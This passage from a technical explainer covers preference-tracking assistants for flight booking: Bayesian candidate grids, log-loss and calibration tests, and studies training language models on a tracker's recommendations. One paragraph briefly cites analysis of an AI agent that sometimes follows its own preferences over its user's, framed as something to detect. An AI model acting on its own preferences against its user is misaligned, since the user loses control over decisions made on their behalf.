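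A booking assistant could copy this by resetting its posterior for the weight on speed and asking about two flights that differ mainly in speed. But the likelihood in *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that the person ignores every other feature after such an explanation, so a traveller who still looks at the price would violate the choice model. Both papers take the list of features as given, so their methods can detect a listed feature that the user taught poorly but not one that is missing from the list.

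### The wrong choice model

A tracker can fail even when the candidate set contains the true vector, as in the earlier examples of an overestimated β and repeated listings. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from a low inferred β whether the candidates or the choice model is wrong.

The candidate set can also fail to cover an account's choices when two people share the account. Suppose one traveller has candidate A's preferences, the other has candidate C's, and each makes half the bookings. Together, they choose the three flights on Menu 1 with probabilities 0.42, 0.19 and 0.39. B is the closest single candidate, so the tracker infers one balanced traveller and recommends flights that suit neither person.

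Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, analyses such mixtures for an AI agent that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. He proves that a mixture of two Luce rules satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if one rule always decides or both have proportional strengths. The builder can therefore test for a mixture by checking whether the odds between two options change with the menu. For the shared account, the odds of F1 over F2 are 1 to 1 when only those two flights are available, but 2.2 to 1 when F3 is added. Suleymanov also shows that with at least four options, the choice probabilities are generally enough to recover both sets of strengths, but not to tell which set is the user's and which is the agent's.

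The test needs dozens of choices from each menu, and one account may never contain that many. Combining the records of many travellers does not help, because the combined choices of people with different preferences violate independence even if each person follows the Luce rule.

### Menus that cannot tell the candidates apart

If every flight on a route is nonstop, candidates that differ only in their weight on stops predict every choice equally well, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior, however often the traveller books. This does no harm until the traveller needs a route with connections. The assistant must then rely on its prior for the weight on stops, even though the tracker has predicted a long history of choices well.

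The ambiguity can be more fundamental. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t. They prove that even with unlimited observations of such people's action sequences, and a model of how they act on their preferences, an observer generally cannot identify the best course of action. In their example, a person buys a gym membership (reward −1), expecting to exercise (−16) and then benefit (30). At the start the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, but at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A tracker of single bookings avoids the mathematics of sequences, but still has to deal with travellers who value their time differently a month ahead and the night before.

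A builder can find the candidates that the data have not separated from the leading one by computing the average KL divergence between the leading candidate and each of the others over all the menus shown so far. Any candidate with a value near zero is still plausible unless the prior made it improbable. If that candidate would lead the assistant to recommend different flights on other routes, the assistant needs a new menu to distinguish it from the leading candidate.

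### Predictive log-loss

The simplest check of the tracker as a whole is its average log-loss, computed from the probability it gave each choice before the user made it. Random guessing scores 1.10 on menus of three flights, so a tracker that does no better on those menus has learned nothing useful for prediction.

Beating random choice is a low standard. The tracker's log-loss on Menu 1 is 1.06 if it puts all its probability on A and the traveller's true weights are (0.7, 0.3). A perfect model would have a log-loss of 1.07 for a careless traveller who really has A's weights and a β of 1. Comparing the tracker with random guessing therefore cannot distinguish a missing candidate from an unpredictable user.

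It is better to compare the average log-loss with its expected value under the tracker's own predictions. If A were true at β = 5, the expected average would be 0.62. The observed average is 0.44 higher, which is about 2.5 standard errors after 20 choices and enough to justify a closer look. But a builder who refits β to the same data would get 2.5, and the excess would disappear. The check also covers only the menus the user has seen. A builder should compute the log-loss separately for different kinds of menu, because the tracker can do badly on one kind even when the overall average is good.

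### A "none of these" candidate

A builder can add a candidate, with a prior of perhaps 1 percent, that gives every option on the menu the same probability. This is equivalent to including β = 0 in the joint grid. If this candidate's posterior rises, the listed candidates predict the user's choices worse than chance, and the assistant should ask a question before recommending anything.

Suppose a traveller twice chooses (0.2, 0.2) over (0.9, 0.9), perhaps because the better flight leaves from an inconvenient airport. At β = 5, A, B and C each give that choice a probability of 0.03, so the new candidate's probability rises from 1 to 75 percent after both choices. With a likelihood floor of ε = 0.05, it rises to only 47 percent, because the floor makes it more plausible that the traveller slipped twice.

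This candidate can't reveal errors that leave the tracker better than chance. For the traveller with (0.7, 0.3), random choice has a divergence of 0.155 and A has 0.121, so A still fits better. Random choice also makes the same predictions as B on Menu 1. A more demanding alternative would give each flight a probability proportional to how often earlier users chose it from similar menus. If this forecast is more accurate than the tracker, the preference model is adding errors.

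### Refining the grid

When most of the posterior probability is on a few neighbouring candidates, the builder can add vectors between them and recompute the posterior from all the user's choices. This requires storing the menus as well as the choices. The prior probability given to the new vectors should be subtracted from their neighbours', so that adding candidates to a region doesn't make it more probable.

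In the example, adding the candidate (0.7, 0.3) between A and B solves the problem. It gains 0.12 nats per choice over A, so its odds relative to A typically reach 99 to 1 after 38 choices. The bound β²δ²/8 shows when refining the set further is no longer worthwhile.

Refinement improves the fit even when the problem is a missing feature. For the traveller who collects points, the best vector on Menu 1 is about (0.76, 0.24). It lowers the divergence from 0.08 to 0.025, but the tracker would estimate that the traveller pays 25 euros to save an hour, when the true figure is 80. Refining around the leading candidates can also miss a better vector elsewhere, so the builder should occasionally replay the choices on a coarse grid over the whole space.

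### Adding features

To decide whether a recorded property such as the airline belongs among the features, the builder can compare how often users choose it with how often the tracker expects them to. Let ψ(o) be 1 if the airline operates option o and 0 otherwise. If we add ψ with a weight of w, the derivative of the log-likelihood at w = 0 is

β (ψ(o) − Σ P(o′ | θ, M) ψ(o′)), with o the chosen option and the sum over all options o′ in M

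If the average over many choices is clearly positive or negative, adding the feature improves the fit.

The result again depends on the menus. With the refined vector, the tracker predicts that the traveller will take the airline's flight 66 percent of the time on Menu 1, and the actual rate is 69 percent. If the airline instead operates G2, the fast flight on Menu 2, the predicted rate is 24 percent and the actual rate is 78 percent. A few bookings from menus where the airline is not the cheapest are therefore more useful than a hundred from Menu 1.

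If the builder tests many properties, some will appear to matter only by chance, so the builder should confirm a new feature on later choices. Each new feature also makes the model more flexible. Bobu and colleagues warn that some candidate in a richer set can explain almost any single input, so detecting a missing preference takes more data, and more varied data. Comparing expected and actual choices works only for properties in the assistant's records. If a traveller avoids an airport because of a bad experience there, the assistant may have to ask why they turned down a flight that looked better.

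## Testing the tracker on simulated and human users

A tracker can find the right preference vector and still give bad forecasts, or forecast well with the wrong vector. A test therefore needs separate measures of three things:

- Recovery: how close the inferred preference vector is to the true one.
- Prediction: how often the tracker picks the option that the user then chooses from a new menu.
- Calibration: whether choices to which the tracker gives a probability of 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time.

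Suppose a traveller has candidate A's weights and a β of 5. The tracker has correctly identified A, so recovery is perfect, but it uses a β of 20. It predicts that the traveller will choose F1 from Menu 1, which happens 79 percent of the time, and no other forecast would be right more often. But it gives F1 a probability of 99.8 percent, so its average log-loss is 1.56, worse than the 1.10 of random guessing. The right β would give 0.62. This overconfidence does no harm if the assistant only makes recommendations, but an assistant that books without asking whenever the tracker gives a flight at least a 95 percent probability would book the wrong flight about one time in five.

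### Measuring each one

A builder can measure recovery only when the true vector is known, which requires simulated users or people who choose according to an assigned preference. Choices identify only β × θ, so the builder should first scale the true and inferred vectors to the same length. Stanley and colleagues reported the correlation between true and inferred altruism, but a correlation does not detect a constant proportional bias. If a tracker always inferred half the true weight on speed, the correlation would still be 1, whereas the average error in euros per hour would reveal the bias.

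Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible. On Menu 1 at β = 5, that maximum is 79 percent for a user with candidate A's preferences and 33 percent for one with candidate B's.

To check calibration, the builder groups predictions with similar probabilities and counts how many were right. Of 200 predictions at 80 percent, about 160 should be right, with a standard error of about 6. If only 140 are right, the tracker is almost certainly overconfident.

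### Users from the candidate set

If the simulated users come from the tracker's prior and choose according to its choice model, Bayes' rule guarantees calibration. For example, if equal numbers of users have vectors A, B and C, and each chooses once from Menu 1 at β = 5, about 67.7 percent of those who take F1 will have vector A, which matches A's posterior probability after that choice. A large deviation from this figure means the program has a bug.

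A test on simulated users also measures how fast the tracker learns. It gives no evidence about real users, because coverage, the choice model and the prior are all correct by construction.

### Five rounds with 624 simulated users

Qiu and colleagues began their 2026 study in *Nature Communications* with a test of this kind. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the simulated user had chosen. After each round, the researchers measured the assistant's accuracy on 100 new menus of three flights, without giving it feedback. The simulated users were the 624 candidates, and they never made mistakes in choosing.

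The tracker matched the user's choice on 58 percent of the new menus after one round and on 81 percent after five. Five choices from menus of three have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, and the candidate set contains 544 distinct directions, so the tracker could not have identified every user by then. Accuracy can still be high because neighbouring directions lead to the same predicted choice on most menus.

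The tracker's score is close to the best that any system could achieve, though Qiu and colleagues describe it as the best. The tracker recommends from the posterior mean, which does not always give the most matches. It also assigns a likelihood of 1 to any choice compatible with a candidate, apparently even when several flights tie. In the flight example, that rule would give A and B equal probability after a choice of F1, but the correct posterior is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

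Ties matter most for users who care only about the number of stops, which takes three values. If each value is equally common, these users' best flights tie on 44 percent of menus, and even someone who knew their weights could predict only 76 percent of their choices. Only four of the 624 candidates represent such users, so the effect on the average is small.

The table gives the percentage of new menus on which each assistant matched the user.

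| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Tracker | 58 | 81 |

The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have followed, so these scores may not apply to current systems. Most of the models hardly improved after the first round. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also tried 30 rounds, step-by-step reasoning and describing the flights with numbers, but none of these helped much.

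The researchers also tested how well the models inferred a user's preferences separately from how well they predicted the user's choices. They asked each model to rate the user's preference for every feature, then used the tracker's decision rule to turn the ratings into a recommendation. For the original models, these recommendations were more accurate than the ones the models gave directly, and the two agreed less than half the time. Describing the tracker's posterior to Gemma in words did not improve its direct recommendations, so part of the failure lies in applying a known preference to a menu of options.

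### People in the assistant's role

The row for people comes from 720 participants, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. Their improvement over the five rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but they ended 34 points below the tracker. Like the language models, they often recommended flights that did not follow from the preferences they had just attributed to the user.

The simulated population probably put models such as Gemma 2 9B at a disadvantage. Its preferences are uniformly distributed, so its members like expensive flights as often as cheap ones. This misleads any assistant whose prior suits real travellers. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 37 percent to around 60 percent when the simulated users' preferences instead matched those that real participants had stated.

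People may do better with fewer quantities to infer, as in Stanley and colleagues' experiment, which had two weights per character. In that experiment, a full grid reproduced participants' predictions better than a few types did. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier cognitive science research has found that people reason as Bayes' rule prescribes in some cases but not in others.

### Training a language model on the tracker's recommendations

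Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the language models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it gave the tracker's recommendation, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the tracker's recommendations |
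|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The tracker's wrong answers make better training data than correct answers, probably because the correct answer in round 1 depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn to derive it from the conversation. The tracker's recommendation depends only on what has happened so far. Random errors do not have the same benefit. When the researchers replaced 40 percent of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45 percent.

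The training conversations covered the same 624 users as the test, though with different menus, so part of the gain could come from learning this particular population. Results on other tasks make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Flight training raised Gemma's accuracy from 37 to 66 percent on hotels and from 54 to 73 percent on real products from an online shop, without further training on either task. The shop results are stronger evidence because the hotel users had the same structure as the flight users, while the shoppers had goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL.

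### People in the user's role

For a more realistic test, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences for the four features and then choose one flight from each of five menus of three. Participants had to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing. The researchers added three shuffled copies of each person's rounds, which made 2,000 interactions from the same 500 people.

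The tracker and the language models trained on its recommendations did considerably worse with human participants than with simulated users. The researchers attribute this to inconsistency in the participants' choices. Participants chose the flight with the highest utility under their own ratings only 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choice. Even an assistant that knew the ratings exactly would therefore have predicted only 60 percent of the choices.

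A tracker with a hard likelihood eliminates the user's stated preference vector after a single choice that disagrees with it. If each choice independently has a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the user's ratings, all five choices agree for only 8 percent of users. The true share of fully consistent users is probably higher, because some people are more consistent than others. If choices were independent, 34 percent of users would be consistent in at least four of the five rounds, and 40 percent actually were. All the models were more accurate for those 40 percent.

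Some of the inconsistency may come from the rating scale. Suppose a traveller with candidate A's weights reports a strong preference for cheap flights and a weak one for fast flights. The scale turns these answers into the vector (1, 0.5), which gives H2 a higher utility than H1 (1.2 against 1.0), but the traveller's real weights give H1 the higher utility (0.83 against 0.80). If the traveller chose H1, the choice would count as inconsistent even though the traveller made no mistake. The 60 percent figure therefore combines errors in choosing with errors in stating preferences, so it cannot be used directly as an estimate of the slip rate.

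The untrained language models, which had done poorly with simulated users, started well with human users but did not improve over the rounds. Most participants preferred cheaper flights, so a model could do well by favoring them for every user. The tracker started without this advantage because its uniform prior has a mean of zero on every feature, which makes all flights equally good before the first choice.

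Qiu and colleagues also tested the assistants on 100 further menus, using choices computed from each participant's ratings. This made the test choices consistent, although the assistants still had to learn from the participants' own inconsistent choices. Gemma trained on the tracker's recommendations ended with the highest accuracy, while the untrained version became less accurate over the rounds. Because the test measures how well an assistant recovers stated preferences, an assistant that learned what a person actually chooses would score lower if those choices differed from the ratings.

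### Why the trained model beat its teacher

With human users, the language models trained on the tracker's recommendations were more accurate than the tracker itself. In a simulation, users chose a flight other than their favourite in a fixed share of rounds, the noise level. Trained Gemma also did better than the tracker there at noise levels between 10 and 60 percent. By the consistency measure, the human participants had a noise level of 40 percent.

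Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, but do not identify a mechanism. The most likely cause is the hard likelihood, under which the true vector remains a candidate after five rounds only if the user makes no mistakes. The chance of that is 59 percent at a noise level of 10 percent, 8 percent at 40 percent and 1 percent at 60 percent. A language model's output depends on the whole conversation, and it has no equivalent of permanently deleting a candidate. Below 10 percent noise, mistakes are rare enough for exact calculation to do better. At 67 percent, the user picks each of the three flights equally often, so no method can learn anything from the choices.

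Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how much random choices reduce the tracker's accuracy by comparing its fifth-round recommendation with the user's true preference. The two matched 81 percent of the time when none of the user's choices were random, 68 percent when one was, and 42 percent when three were.

If the hard likelihood is the cause, the comparison is weak evidence about symbolic models in general, because a likelihood floor would remove most of the problem. Rerunning the noisy simulation with a floor would show whether it is. Until then, the result is not a good reason to replace a tracker with a language model.

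Contradictory choices can also rule out every candidate, which leaves the posterior undefined. Qiu and colleagues do not say what their program does in this case. Tsvilodub and colleagues mention that noisy choices made the tracker's posterior flatter, which is surprising for a hard likelihood. Choices based on real preferences tend to be consistent with many candidates, so a random choice leaves fewer candidates on average and should make the posterior sharper. The program may return to a uniform distribution when no candidate is left, which could explain the flattening. Anyone who reuses such a tracker on human data should check how the code handles an empty candidate set, because this may affect a large share of users.

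### Agreement with the tracker

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the earlier study: the original, one trained on correct answers and one trained on the tracker's recommendations. The share of a model's recommendations that match the tracker's, which they call Bayes accuracy, was 84 percent for the version trained on the tracker's recommendations and 69 percent for the version trained on correct answers.

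Bayes accuracy measures how often a model agrees with the tracker, so it is useful only where the tracker is a good standard. With three random choices, the tracker matches the user's preference only 42 percent of the time, so agreeing with it is weak evidence that a model has inferred that preference. Both trained versions agreed with the tracker significantly less often on these conversations. Neither shuffling the rounds nor changing a single choice made a significant difference.

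When the tracker-trained model disagreed with the tracker, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the tracker's second choice and 17 percent to its last. For the model trained on correct answers, these figures were 48 and 26 percent. The tracker-trained model disagreed mostly on menus where the tracker rated the flights about equally, so many of its errors would matter little to the user.

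Tsvilodub and colleagues describe both trained models as more decisive than the tracker. The model trained on the tracker gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, and the model trained on correct answers gave 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the tracker. But the 0.46 comes from a softmax with β = 1, and these simulated users never made mistakes. The tracker was right 81 percent of the time, so 0.46 is far too low as a forecast of the user's choice. It is better to compare the trained models' probabilities with their own accuracies after five rounds, which Qiu and colleagues measured at 76 percent for the tracker-trained model and 61 percent for the other. These accuracies suggest that the tracker-trained model's confidence was about right on average and the other model was overconfident. This is only a rough check of calibration, because the figures come from slightly different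 tests and a correct average can hide errors at high and low probabilities.

### Looking for the posterior inside a language model

A language model could agree with the tracker without representing the user's preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. The probes had to reproduce the tracker's probabilities for the five levels of each feature.

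After four rounds, the KL divergence of the probes' estimates from the tracker's beliefs was 0.25 for the tracker-trained model and 0.40 for the model trained on correct answers. A uniform guess would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Information about the tracker's beliefs became readable between about layers 15 and 25 of the model's 42. The probes found almost none of it in the original Gemma.

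A probe may be able to read information that the model doesn't use in its recommendation. To test this, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the 500 conversations with the strongest evidence for one preference, such as a liking for long flights. They blended this average into the activations of other conversations and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the tracker's would have. Their score averages how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have. A model that never switched would score 0.5.

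The tracker-trained model scored 0.77, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on correct answers scored barely above 0.5. Inserting the tracker-trained model's activations into it raised its score to 0.61, so better beliefs closed only part of the gap. The two models also seem to differ in how they use those beliefs.

In a further experiment, the researchers applied the tracker's decision rule, outside the model, to the beliefs that the probes had decoded. This raised agreement with the tracker by only 2 points, to 86 percent, for the tracker-trained model, and by 9 points, to 78 percent, for the other model, so this second model contained information about the user that its recommendations did not fully reflect.

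The model's beliefs are not stored in one place that a builder could inspect like a table of posteriors. Changing a single layer at a single position had no effect on the recommendation, and the successful intervention covered 8 layers and 33 tokens (pieces of text). The model also seems to mostly gather the evidence anew for each recommendation rather than update a running posterior. When the researchers blocked its access to all but the previous round's feedback, agreement with the tracker fell from 84 to 56 percent. When they let it consult all the earlier choices at the end but blocked the links between rounds, agreement fell only to 68 percent. Because both restrictions lowered agreement, neither updating a running posterior nor gathering the evidence anew fully describes the model's method.

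These findings depend on the language model. Inserting beliefs had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though probes could read the beliefs in both. The method also needs a working tracker to supply the probes' target probabilities, and a builder who has one would find it simpler to use the tracker itself. The probes are more interesting for tasks like the online shop, where nobody can list the candidates, but those tasks have no target probabilities.

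### A test protocol

A builder can start with simulated users from the candidate set to find bugs, then break one assumption at a time. The table shows why this is worth doing. The tracker has candidates A, B and C, a β of 5 and no likelihood floor, and it has converged on one candidate after many choices from Menu 1. The numbers in brackets are the best that a forecaster who knew everything about the user could achieve.

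| Simulated user | Tracker settles on | Accuracy on Menu 1, % | Log-loss on Menu 1 | Accuracy on H1 against H2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, β = 5 | A | 79 (79) | 0.62 (0.62) | 54 (54) |
| A, β = 5, with 20% random clicks | A | 70 (70) | 0.84 (0.80) | 53 (53) |
| A, β = 1 | B | 33 (44) | 1.10 (1.07) | 49 (51) |
| (0.7, 0.3), β = 5 | A | 59 (59) | 1.06 (0.94) | 37 (63) |

The slips do little harm here. For the careless user with β = 1, the tracker picks the wrong candidate, but its log-loss is only slightly worse than the best possible, so a builder who checked only the log-loss would miss the error. For the user between A and B, the tracker predicts choices on Menu 1 as accurately as possible but does worse than a coin toss on the new menu.

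A full test would include the following:

1. **Users off the grid.** Draw preference vectors from a continuous distribution, so that most fall between candidates. Give some users a preference for something the features leave out, such as an airline. Report the utility that the recommendations cost them as well as the accuracy, because confusing two similar vectors may cost almost nothing.
2. **Users with slips.** Replace 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the choices with random clicks, while the tracker keeps its usual settings. Record how often the true candidate ends up with almost no probability, and check what the program does when no candidate fits.
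3. **Users with a different β.** Try a quarter of the tracker's β and four times as much. Low values can lead the tracker to the wrong candidate, and high values show how much it loses by learning too slowly.
4. **Held-out menus.** Keep back whole kinds of menu, such as routes with connections or flights that differ only in price. The 100 new menus in Qiu and colleagues' test came from the same distribution as the menus used for learning, so they could not show whether the tracker works on a different kind of route.

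The builder should also test these conditions in combination, since a floor or a β that works for one problem may fail when two occur together. Each run should compare the tracker with two simple baselines: an assistant that recommends the most popular kind of flight to everyone, and the tracker using only its prior. The untrained language models' early success with human users shows how strong such baselines can be.

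The last stage tests the tracker on people, whose true weights nobody knows. Their stated preferences are an imperfect substitute, so it helps to show some menus twice, far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answers. If a person chooses the options on a menu with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, they make the same choice both times with probability r = Σ pᵢ². The best possible accuracy in predicting their choice is the largest pᵢ, which always lies between r and √r. On Menu 1, a user with candidate A and β = 5 would repeat their choice 66 percent of the time, so the best possible accuracy must be between 66 and 81 percent, and it is in fact 79 percent.

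The same limits hold for averages over many people and menus. If travellers repeat 60 percent of their choices, no tracker can predict more than 77 percent of them, so 70 percent is a good result. With 500 independent choices, the standard error of an accuracy near 70 percent is about 2 points. A smaller study therefore can't reliably distinguish two trackers whose accuracies differ by less than about 5 points, unless it tests both on the same choices.
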